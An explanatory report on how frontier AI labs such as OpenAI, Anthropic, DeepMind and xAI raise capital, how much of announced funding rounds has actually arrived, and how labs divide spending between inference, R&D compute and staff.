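# How frontier AI labs divide the capital they raise between current spending and reserves

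## Where a lab's money comes from and where it goes

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of a larger company, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. This requires computing capacity (compute), which labs buy, lease or rent, and which they have usually had to pay for before customers' money came in. They therefore raise capital from investors and lenders, lately tens of billions of dollars at a time. A lab spends some of this money immediately on compute and staff, commits some to future payments under supplier contracts, and keeps some as cash. The committed money and the cash overlap, because money due to a supplier in 2028 can stay in the lab's bank account until then.

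### Independent labs and labs inside a parent company

Measured by compute, the five frontier labs at the end of 2025 were OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), according to estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI. The labs differ in whose money they spend.

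OpenAI and Anthropic are independent companies. Each sells its own shares, borrows in its own name and keeps its own reserve of unspent cash and readily saleable securities. The reserve rises when investors pay in and falls when bills exceed what customers pay. An independent lab can run out of money, so it makes sense to ask how long its reserve will last. Both labs own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

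Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are funded from the budgets of Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta. DeepMind's spending therefore depends on what Alphabet can afford and chooses to give it. Alphabet's earnings cover most of its investment, but no longer all of it. In the third quarter of 2026, its capital spending was $51.4 billion, or 121% of its operating cash flow, according to Rijo (2026) in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Alphabet also sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes that quarter.

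Those sums cover the whole company, including data centres that serve Google's cloud customers and its other AI products. Outsiders can only estimate the lab's share. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to between 1.0 and 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. It says the range is wide because it is uncertain how Google divides its capacity.

xAI has features of both arrangements. Elon Musk founded it as a separate company, and it is now part of SpaceX, his rocket and satellite business, which raised $75 billion when it listed its shares in June 2026. It depends on a parent's budget, as DeepMind does, but SpaceX publishes results for its AI business as a separate segment, which it calls Super Intelligence. That segment had revenue of $7.56 billion and capital spending of $16.44 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment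 Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

The segment covers more than a lab, since it also includes $538 million of advertising revenue and income from renting out computing capacity. Anthropic is one of the customers for that capacity, so part of one lab's compute bill is a competitor's revenue. SpaceX's cash is even harder to assign. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator, gives only a company-wide figure of $51.3 billion in cash and cash equivalents at the end of September, and that money is also available for rockets and satellites.

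### Sources and uses of money

Equity is money that investors pay for new shares, and the lab never has to pay it back. Private funding rounds mostly raise equity, as does an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 raised $81.34 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026).

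The lab receives slightly less than the headline figure, because existing shareholders can sell some of their own shares in the same offering and keep the proceeds, and the underwriting banks take a fee. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, existing shareholders planned to sell about 23.6 million of the 825 million shares then on offer, or roughly 3%.

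Debt brings in cash that the lab must repay with interest. Convertible notes are debt that can turn into shares, so their holders gain if the lab becomes more valuable. Borrowing can also pay for a lab's compute without any cash passing through the lab. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financing vehicle that bought Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion.

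The remaining source is revenue, what customers pay to use the models. Anthropic's came to $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

Compute is the biggest cost, at least for Anthropic. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Since the company ran a small operating loss in those months, compute made up a little over half of its operating costs. Labs divide compute between R&D (experiments, data generation and training) and inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI gave R&D the larger share in 2024 and split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025.

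Labs also pay staff and buy equipment, and they hold what is left. Rent on hardware is a running cost, while purchased servers count as capital spending. Comparing Anthropic's capital spending with SpaceX's would therefore make Anthropic look far more frugal than it is.

### The cash identity

One equation connects all of these flows over any period:

**closing cash = opening cash + capital received + cash from operations − capital spending**

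Capital received is money from investors or lenders that has reached the lab, minus any debt the lab has repaid. Cash from operations is what customers paid minus what the lab paid for rented compute, staff and other running costs. It is negative when the lab pays out more than it takes in. Capital spending is what the lab paid for its own equipment and buildings. "Cash" here includes securities that can be readily sold, because a lab that moves a billion dollars from a bank account into government bonds has not spent it.

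Take an invented lab that starts the year with $2 billion. In January it raises $10 billion. Suppose that all of it arrives in cash that month, though real rounds often come in tranches (instalments) or partly in computing services instead of money. In February the lab signs a contract with a cloud provider for $10 billion of compute, at $2 billion a year for five years, starting the following January. Over the year customers pay the lab $3 billion, and it pays out $6 billion for staff, compute it already rents and other running costs, so cash from operations is −$3 billion. It also buys $1 billion of servers. In billions of dollars, its closing cash is:

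2 + 10 − 3 − 1 = 8

By December, the lab has raised $10 billion, promised $10 billion to a cloud provider and has $8 billion in the bank. These figures add up to $28 billion, but the lab never had more than $12 billion. Its cash burn, the net cash it used before new funding, was $4 billion. The cloud contract has not yet affected the lab's cash. The first payment of $2 billion is due next year and will be counted within cash from operations. Because the contract is larger than the bank balance, the lab can pay for it in full only if revenue grows or investors put in more money.

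The equation also works backwards, giving a lab's net spending from the capital it has raised and the cash it has left. In an October blog post, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as showing that it had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand. Operations and capital spending together had therefore used up about $10 billion of the capital raised since its founding. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic "has spent very little money", but this is true only of net spending. Total spending was much larger, and customers' payments covered most of it.

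Earlier in the year, the data firm PitchBook (2026) had written that Anthropic "has deployed $126.8 billion in total capital". The figure makes sense as capital that investors had put in or promised, but the lab can't have spent that much, given its cash balance.

### Expenses, payments and obligations

An expense is a cost recorded in the period when the lab uses something up. A cash payment happens when money leaves the lab's bank account. A future obligation is a binding promise to pay for something the lab has not yet received.

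The invented lab paid $1 billion for servers this year, but if they last five years, its accounts will show an expense of $200 million in each of those years. If it rents compute in December and pays the invoice in January, it records the expense this year but makes the payment next year. The $10 billion cloud contract is not yet an expense or a payment, but it would appear in the notes to the accounts, where companies disclose their commitments.

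News reports often use "spent" to describe a recorded expense rather than cash paid. Reuters' *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. This figure is the recorded expense of $8.945 billion, and the cash paid for compute in those months may have been more or less.

The gap is widest for net losses, which can be far larger than the cash used. A company may have to record a rise in the value of its convertible notes as a loss even though it pays nothing out. Anthropic's net loss for that half-year was $80.7 billion. Of this, $72.4 billion came from convertible notes, while the operating loss was $693 million and operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash, according to EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026). Treating the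 net loss as cash burn would wrongly suggest that in six months the company had used up more than half of the $141 billion it had ever raised.

Obligations can mislead in the opposite direction because they don't appear in profit or loss. By November 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Alphabet's commitments came to $1.08 trillion and extend past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

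### Which evidence to trust

The best evidence is a lab's own audited accounts. Companies that list their shares in the United States must file these with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), first in a registration statement called an S-1 and then in regular reports. The SEC does not vouch for the numbers, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice saying so on its cover. Auditors check full years, so the interim 2026 figures that Anthropic and SpaceX have filed so far are unaudited.

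The next source is filings by a lab's investors and suppliers. These companies face the same legal duties, but they disclose only their own side of a deal, and only if it matters to their own shareholders. Amazon's quarterly report is one of the sources for its April 2026 investment in Anthropic, which AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists as $5 billion upfront and up to $20 billion more on milestones. Such filings can supply terms that are hard to find elsewhere. Cape Fear Advisors found in SpaceX's prospectus that Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and that either side can cancel on ninety days' notice. But filings can also omit deals. CoreWeave announced a deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release and didn't mention it in any of its SEC filings.

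Investor documents that reach the press rank third, because the lab chooses what goes into them and reporters pass on only parts. Anthropic's S-1 provides a check on their accuracy. Before the filing appeared, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* collected press reports of $4.8 billion in revenue for the first quarter of 2026, and projections of $10.9 billion in revenue and $559 million in operating profit for the second. The filed figures were about $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $974 million. The reported revenue was close in both quarters, but the profit forecast was well below the filed figure.

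Anthropic told investors in October that third-quarter revenue had reached $16.8 billion, and it later filed $16.96 billion. The press also reported an "adjusted" operating margin of 11%, which implies a profit of about $1.8 billion, but the accounts show an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic booked $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme that quarter, and leaving them out would explain most of the difference. Revenue figures from investor documents are usually safe to use, but profit figures need to be defined.

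Leaked drafts of a filing are better sources than investor presentations because they contain the accounts themselves. The net loss that Reuters reported from a draft of Anthropic's prospectus matched the public version five days later. But drafts go out of date. The same draft listed compute and infrastructure commitments of at least $518 billion, well below November's total, which also includes leases and contracts signed since September.

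Outside estimates are the least reliable source, but they are the only source for some questions. The better ones, like Epoch AI's, include error ranges and a description of the method.

Of the independent labs, OpenAI has the least public information about its finances. It had filed for a listing by June 2026, but its S-1 is still confidential, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the listing in 2027. OpenAI has been more open about its compute. It is the only one of the five to have published its capacity over time, which grew from about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later.

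| Lab | Whose cash it spends | Best evidence in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own | Its S-1 and amendments, with accounts to 30 September 2026 | 2026 figures unaudited |
| OpenAI | Its own | Investor documents in the press, filings by investors and suppliers, its own statements on capacity | No public accounts |
| xAI | SpaceX's | SpaceX's filings, with separate AI segment results | No separate cash balance, and a segment wider than the lab |
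| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's | Alphabet's filings, outside estimates of compute | The lab's share of spending |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's | Meta's filings, outside estimates of compute | The lab's share of spending |

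## How much of an announced funding round has arrived

The cash identity uses capital received, but funding announcements rarely give that figure. They usually give committed capital, which is money that investors have agreed to provide but that may arrive in stages, depend on conditions or come in a form other than cash. On 31 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it had closed a funding round with "$122 billion in committed capital". Its cash balance implies that at most about $37 billion of this had arrived by the end of that day.

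### From the headline to capital received

The capital a lab has received from a funding round is the announced amount minus any part that investors have not signed for, do not yet have to pay, will provide in kind, or will pay to someone other than the lab.

Some announced money rests on no binding contract. In September 2025 OpenAI and Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in steps, as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt of new computing capacity (Fortune, 2025). A letter of intent records a plan and usually obliges neither side to pay. In December the two companies still had no final agreement (Fortune, 2025), and Nvidia cautioned in its quarterly filing that there was "no assurance that any investment will be completed on expected terms". They later replaced the plan with a $30 billion purchase of shares, described in eWeek's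 *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet*. The $100 billion therefore does not count as capital received, and adding it to the $30 billion would overstate Nvidia's investment.

Investors can take months to pay money they have committed in a signed agreement. In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, committed up to $40 billion to OpenAI, part of it on behalf of co-investors. Up to $30 billion of that depended on OpenAI changing how its for-profit arm shared out profits, according to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI had until the end of the year to make the change, with some leeway into early 2026. It reorganised in October, and SoftBank met its commitment in full on 26 December by paying the last $22.5 billion, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Most of the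 money took almost nine months to arrive.

Payment in kind is harder to spot, because the announcement may give only a dollar value. The best-known case is Microsoft's early funding of OpenAI. The two companies became partners in 2019, and Microsoft invested $10 billion in January 2023, according to Signal IA Rouge's *Accelerating the next phase of AI*. The press reported at the time that much of this would come in instalments and as credit for Azure, the Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI already used.

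Suppose an investor provides $10 billion, of which $6 billion is cloud credit. Capital received is $4 billion, because the credit is not a cash receipt. The credit reduces the cash the lab later pays for compute. If the lab was going to rent from that supplier anyway, credit is nearly as good as cash, but the lab can't use it to pay salaries or a rival cloud provider.

Convertible notes create a risk of counting the same money twice. The lab gets cash when the investor buys the notes and nothing more when they convert into shares. Amazon bought $8.0 billion of notes from Anthropic between 2023 and 2025. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Amazon valued the notes still outstanding at $42.2 billion and the shares from converted notes at $32.0 billion. Its stake was therefore valued at $74.2 billion, but Anthropic received only $8.0 billion for it.

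A lab receives no money when existing holders sell their shares. One such sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026). These sales can also be part of a fundraising round. The Decoder cites a report that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in the company, might sell several billion dollars of its shares to financial investors during the 2026 round. If it did, and if the $122 billion includes those shares, the sale reduces the most OpenAI can receive by the same amount.

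Credit lines need to be counted separately from funding rounds because they add to a lab's cash only when it borrows. Alongside the round, OpenAI announced that it had expanded its revolving credit facility, which lets it borrow when it chooses, to about $4.7 billion. It had not yet borrowed any of that money.

### OpenAI's $122 billion round

OpenAI announced the round twice, so adding the two totals would double-count money. In February it announced $110 billion, with up to $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. By the end of March other investors had added $12 billion. These included Microsoft, several investment firms and individuals who put in more than $3 billion through their banks.

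Investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the round, and the announced valuation of $852 billion adds the full $122 billion to that. It includes money that OpenAI may not receive until 2028, if at all, so it does not show how much has arrived.

Amazon initially paid $15 billion of its $50 billion, as reported. According to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice that US-listed companies file after important events, Amazon was obliged to buy $15 billion of shares on 31 March. Its quarterly report confirms that it did so. The cash flow statement in that report also shows that Amazon spent $15.4 billion on acquisitions, stakes in private companies and similar items, which is consistent with a cash payment.

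Amazon must buy the remaining $35 billion of shares when OpenAI meets "specified milestones" or lists its shares in the United States, whichever comes first. The public filings do not disclose the milestones. The Decoder cites a report that the condition is either a listing or the achievement of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined level at which AI matches people across most kinds of work. The commitment ends if Amazon has not invested the money by 31 December 2028, or by an earlier date in certain circumstances.

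Under the contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), Amazon must pay four weeks after OpenAI gives notice of a listing or five business days after OpenAI publicly files its S-1, whichever is later. OpenAI's confidential S-1 does not count as a public filing. The money could arrive before trading starts. Amazon doesn't have to pay if OpenAI is insolvent or has agreed to sell itself, or if the purchase lacks the regulatory approvals it needs. Further conditions, including some under the heading "Commercial Agreements", are blacked out.

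Amazon can also buy the shares early. The share counts in the contract give the same price for both parts, about $688 a share. Amazon can therefore buy at the March 2026 price until the end of 2028, however much OpenAI's value has risen. OpenAI can require the purchase only once it has met a milestone or given notice of a listing.

SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) sets out three payments of $10 billion, on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October, Japan time, and a listing could bring the later two forward. The published terms mention only customary closing conditions and no performance target. They don't support the argument in Analytics Drift's *OpenAI Raised $122 Billion. The Math Still Doesn't Close* (2026) that the instalments let SoftBank assess OpenAI's progress before it pays the rest.

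SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) and *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) announce its first two payments. SoftBank borrowed the full $10 billion for each under a bridge facility, a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with other funding, so its ability to pay has depended on its lenders. Amazon is in a stronger position because it guarantees the commitment of the subsidiary that buys the shares and held $143.1 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of March.

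Nvidia's $30 billion share of OpenAI's round appears to be in cash, although Analytics Drift asserts that it is "not cash at all" and consists of dedicated computing capacity. Nvidia's filings do not name the OpenAI stake, but its quarterly report shows that it paid $18.6 billion in cash for stakes in private companies and infrastructure funds in the three months to 26 April 2026. Its net additions to private-company shares over the same months were $17.9 billion. Because the two figures are so close, Nvidia is unlikely to have used chips to pay for a large stake.

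OpenAI announced the investment on 27 February, within Nvidia's quarter, so the same figures imply that Nvidia had paid at most $18.6 billion of the $30 billion by 26 April. The true figure is probably lower, since Nvidia had other investments to pay for. Three months later, Nvidia still had $25 billion of equity investments to make in AI model makers and other private companies, including $18 billion by January 2027, according to its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026). The filing does not show how much of this is owed to OpenAI.

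The claim that Nvidia invested in kind may come from a commercial deal OpenAI announced with the round, to use five gigawatts of capacity on Nvidia's systems. The $100 billion investment that Nvidia had planned earlier, since abandoned, was also to be in cash, according to Newsio's *Nvidia's investment in OpenAI will be in cash* (2025).

| Investor | Share of headline | Schedule | Conditions | Evidence of payment |
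|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | $15 billion on 31 March 2026, $35 billion by the end of 2028 | For the $35 billion: undisclosed milestones or a US listing, plus closing conditions | $15 billion paid |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | $10 billion each on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October 2026 | Customary closing conditions | First two payments made |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Probably in cash, and at most $18.6 billion by 26 April |
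| Other investors | $12 billion | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None in public filings |

### Testing the headline against the cash balance

OpenAI's own cash offers a check that does not depend on what the investors disclose. Its cash and marketable securities rose from $40 billion at the end of December 2025 to just over $73 billion at the end of March 2026, and it burned $3.7 billion in between. These figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports* (2026), which relies on press accounts of documents that OpenAI gave its shareholders. Rearranging the cash identity gives:

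**capital received = closing cash − opening cash + cash burn**

In billions of dollars, that is:

73 − 40 + 3.7 = 36.7

About $37 billion came in during the quarter, or 30% of $122 billion.

Amazon's $15 billion, SoftBank's first $10 billion and the other investors' $12 billion also add up to $37 billion, but that doesn't prove that these were the payments. Japan is more than half a day ahead of California, so SoftBank's payment on 1 April may have reached OpenAI on 31 March or slightly later. If it arrived after the quarter ended, about $10 billion must have come from somewhere else, most likely Nvidia. Either way, Analytics Drift's estimate that OpenAI received only about $25 billion at once looks too low, because it leaves out the smaller investors.

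Money from earlier rounds could distort the test. SoftBank's $22.5 billion from the 2025 round arrived six days before the quarter began, so it was already in the opening balance. If it had arrived a week later, the same calculation would have given about $59 billion, and nearly half of the new round would have seemed to have arrived.

Other items, such as employees' payments for shares or a rise in the value of OpenAI's securities, could have the same effect on a smaller scale. They would count towards the $37 billion without being part of the round, so 30% is best read as a maximum. The true share could be higher, however, if OpenAI spent money on something the burn figure leaves out, such as buying another company or repurchasing its own shares, because more than $37 billion would then have come in.

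The opening and closing balances must also measure the same thing. OpenAI's leaked 2025 accounts show just over $50 billion in assets at the end of the year, about half of it in cash, according to Quartz (2026). This is consistent with the $40 billion opening balance, which includes securities. Subtracting only the $25 billion in cash from a closing balance that includes securities would put receipts at about $52 billion, which is about $15 billion too high.

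The test covers only the first quarter, and more of the round has arrived since. SoftBank's July payment brings the total to about $47 billion, or $57 billion if its first payment was not included in the March balance. If SoftBank also paid on schedule in October, and Nvidia and the smaller investors have paid everything they promised, OpenAI has received $87 billion, or 71% of the announced amount. The other $35 billion is Amazon's and will not arrive until OpenAI meets a milestone or gives notice of a listing, unless Amazon chooses to pay early. These figures exclude OpenAI's separate, smaller round of autumn 2026.

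### Amazon's staged investment in Anthropic

In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic upfront and up to $20 billion more later. According to Amazon's quarterly report, none of the $20 billion was available at the start, and parts of it become available as Amazon reaches milestones for delivering computing capacity to Anthropic.

The milestones measure Amazon's performance, not Anthropic's, so if Amazon builds data centres late, Anthropic gets both its compute and access to the money late. Once part of the money is available, Anthropic decides whether and when to draw it. Amazon pays cash and receives convertible notes, or ordinary shares if Anthropic has already listed.

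The facility expires 30 months after a listing. Anthropic listed in November 2026, so it can draw the money until about May 2029. The money counts as capital received only once Anthropic draws it, even if it is available on request. Until then, the facility works more like a credit line, which makes a cash shortage less likely without adding to the reserve.

Amazon also had an option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's later funding rounds, and each dollar invested this way would reduce the facility by a dollar. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026) reports that Amazon invested $10 billion during the second quarter, which equals the agreed $5 billion plus the full amount of the option. If Amazon did use the option, the facility has shrunk to $15 billion.

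The second $5 billion would then have replaced part of the promised $20 billion, leaving the most Amazon could invest under the 2026 agreement at $25 billion. Including the $8 billion of earlier notes, Anthropic had received $18 billion from Amazon by the end of June, out of a possible $33 billion. Adding the option to the full facility would instead give a possible total of $38 billion.

### When investors are also suppliers

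Amazon and Nvidia sell OpenAI the computing capacity that it spends most of its money on. Critics call investments from such suppliers circular, because the lab uses the money to buy from them. When Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion, OpenAI agreed to expand its $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business by $100 billion over eight years.

In a column written before the round closed, The Information argues that the numbers "don't make sense" as ordinary investments, given OpenAI's cash burn and uncertain path to profit. It suggests that the investors had other motives. Nvidia can fend off competitors and lock in sales, while Microsoft and Amazon gain cloud business. The money also reassures lenders to OpenAI's other suppliers, such as Oracle, whose bonds had come under pressure because so much of its future revenue depended on OpenAI. If this is right, the investments are weaker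 evidence of OpenAI's prospects than the same sum from investors with nothing to sell. The suppliers would also have funded some of their own sales growth.

OpenAI paid Microsoft, one of its investors, $17.2 billion in 2025, according to Quartz. That was more than OpenAI's revenue of $13.07 billion that year. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Microsoft received about half of what OpenAI spent.

OpenAI replies that the investment only gets construction started. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said of the earlier Nvidia plan that Nvidia was providing some equity at the outset but "will get paid for all those chips", according to Crypto News Navigator. On this view, the chips are ordinary purchases that customers' payments will eventually cover. The Next Web's *NVIDIA tops $40bn in AI equity bets in 2026* (2026) notes that some analysts see Nvidia's deals as vertical integration, in which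 a company extends its control over more stages of its supply chain.

The amounts partly support that reply. Even if Amazon pays its full $50 billion, that is only 36% of the $138 billion that OpenAI has agreed to spend on Amazon's cloud. The rest has to come from customers or other investors, so Amazon is not simply paying for its own sales. But this also means that much depends on OpenAI's revenue growing. If growth falls short, Amazon stands to lose both a customer and much of the value of its stake.

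Amazon's first payment of $15 billion counts as capital received even if OpenAI spends it on Amazon's cloud services, because it arrived as cash that OpenAI could have used to pay staff or another cloud provider. The circular arrangement, however, leaves less of that cash free for other uses. Spread evenly over eight years, the $100 billion expansion would cost OpenAI $12.5 billion a year, so the $15 billion would cover a little over a year of it.

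Cash from a supplier can work much like cloud credit if a contract binds the lab to spend the same amount with that supplier. Suppose one lab receives $10 billion in cash from a supplier and signs a contract to spend $10 billion with it, while another lab receives $10 billion in credit from a different supplier. Only the first lab has received capital, but if neither would otherwise have bought that compute, both end up with the same computing capacity and no extra money for anything else. The first lab has more control over timing, because it can use the cash elsewhere until the bills arrive.

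Anthropic's facility with Amazon gives it less of that flexibility. Amazon makes money available as it delivers capacity, so Anthropic gets access to the cash at about the time it has to start paying for the compute.

Suppliers can also support a lab without giving it any money. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for an OpenAI affiliate at a data centre site in Ohio. The guarantees mostly take effect as each phase of the site is completed, and Nvidia expects the first phase in its 2029 financial year. They may help OpenAI lease capacity that a landlord would otherwise refuse it, but they add nothing to the capital OpenAI has received, and its affiliate still owes the rent.

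## What labs spend money on now

Labs pool the capital they raise with customers' payments. In 2025, revenue covered less than half of costs at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and investors made up most of the difference. Anthropic's revenue has nearly covered its costs in 2026, while OpenAI planned to spend far more on compute alone than it expected to earn.

### Splitting the bill

A lab's spending divides into R&D compute, inference, staff and everything else, such as marketing, offices and legal work. Labs seldom publish the split, so outsiders work it out from total costs and the gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. At an AI lab nearly all of that direct cost is inference, which gives:

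**inference = revenue × (1 − gross margin)**

Epoch AI used this method to estimate Anthropic's spending in 2025. According to press reports, Anthropic was projecting in December that it would end the year with revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, so its costs came to about $9.7 billion. At a gross margin of 40%, inference would account for $2.7 billion of that. The same reports put training at $4.1 billion, which Epoch AI counts as R&D compute. The remaining $2.9 billion covers staff and everything else.

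Epoch AI warns that these figures are speculative, but Anthropic's later filings support the $6.8 billion compute total. The company recorded $4.38 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the first nine months of 2025, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. To reach $6.8 billion, it would have had to spend about $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $2.0 billion in the third, which is plausible given how fast it was growing. There is no similar check on the split between R&D and inference.

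Better data exist for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. The table shows each kind of spending as a share of costs, based on Epoch AI's figures.

| Company and period | Total costs | R&D compute | Inference | Staff | Other | Revenue as share of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 42% | 28% | 30% with other | – | 46% |
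| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $314 million | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% | 17% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $312 million | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% | 9% |

R&D compute was the largest expense at all three labs. Inference took a much bigger share of spending at Anthropic than at the other two because Anthropic had far more customers to serve.

### What R&D compute pays for

Labs use a minority of their R&D compute to train the models they release. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI, with about $5 billion for R&D and $1.8 billion for inference. The final training runs for released models cost about $500 million. The rest of the R&D spending went on experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

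Epoch AI based its estimate on press accounts of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the final quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research, which brought the R&D total to $5 billion. Final training runs made up roughly 10% of R&D compute on that assumption. Their share would be 8% if the cost was spread over three years, for a total of $6 billion, and 12% with no adjustment, for a total of $4 billion.

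The cost of the final runs is less certain. Epoch AI estimated it for GPT-4.5, the largest model of that period, by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and the rental price. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The three low values give $130 million and the three high values $1.2 billion, though the true cost is unlikely to be near either extreme. Even $1.2 billion would be less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute.

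Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared this result with the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai. They took R&D compute spending from the listing documents and estimated the cost of each final run from the number of arithmetic operations it needed:

**cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed per hour × utilisation) × price per chip-hour**

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. A run of 10²⁴ operations at 25% utilisation would take about 1.1 million chip-hours on the H800 chips that Denain and Wu assumed, and would cost about $2.2 million at $2 an hour. They didn't know the true utilisation or price, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges, mostly 15% to 35% for utilisation and $1.50 to $3 for price. They also matched each period of spending to models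 released a quarter later, because a lab pays for development before the release.

Final training runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, with a range of 6% to 24%. The 12% figure understates the share for MiniMax's other models, because Denain and Wu could not also remove Hailuo's experiments from the R&D total.

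A company behind the frontier should be able to copy ideas that have already worked, skip many experiments and put more of its budget into final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. The shares also measure spending, not computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs make up a larger share of computation than of spending.

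Anthropic has published a different breakdown of its R&D compute. About 6% went to safety work and about 12% to research driven by AI systems in the week of 13–20 July 2026, which may not be typical, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures to help the public track AI development. If every lab published such figures regularly, outsiders would have to guess much less about how labs use their compute.

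### When a lab needs outside capital

Labs pool revenue with investors' money, so no investor's dollar can be matched to a particular experiment. The most useful convention for dividing costs between the two applies revenue first to inference, then to staff and overheads, and last to R&D compute. This order makes sense because a lab has to serve its customers to earn anything but can postpone an experiment.

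The invented lab from earlier received $3 billion from customers and paid out $6 billion in running costs. Suppose these were $1.5 billion for inference, $1 billion for staff, $0.5 billion for other costs and $3 billion for R&D compute. In billions of dollars:

- Revenue minus inference: 3 − 1.5 = 1.5
- After staff and other costs: 1.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 0
- After R&D compute: 0 − 3 = −3
- After $1 billion of servers: −3 − 1 = −4

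Customer revenue covered all of the lab's spending except R&D compute and the servers. Investors funded those with $4 billion, which equals the lab's cash burn.

If revenue and inference costs had both been three times as high, the lab would have had $3 billion left after staff and other costs, enough to pay for all its R&D compute. It would have needed outside capital only for the servers. But if it had also tripled its R&D compute to $9 billion, it would have needed $7 billion from investors, more than it needed before any of these increases. A lab with a profitable product can therefore still depend on investors if it expands R&D fast enough.

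Anthropic's estimated accounts for 2025 show the same pattern. After paying for inference, the company had $1.8 billion left from revenue of $4.5 billion, which was $1.1 billion less than it needed for staff and other costs. Outside capital therefore had to cover that shortfall and all $4.1 billion of R&D compute, except for any costs that Anthropic paid in shares.

### Anthropic in 2026

*Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for R&D. The R&D figure can't be right as described, because it exceeds the $8.945 billion that EconoTimes found in the same filing for all compute, a total that agrees with the nine-month accounts. The $9.7 billion is probably Anthropic's whole R&D expense, including researchers'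 pay.

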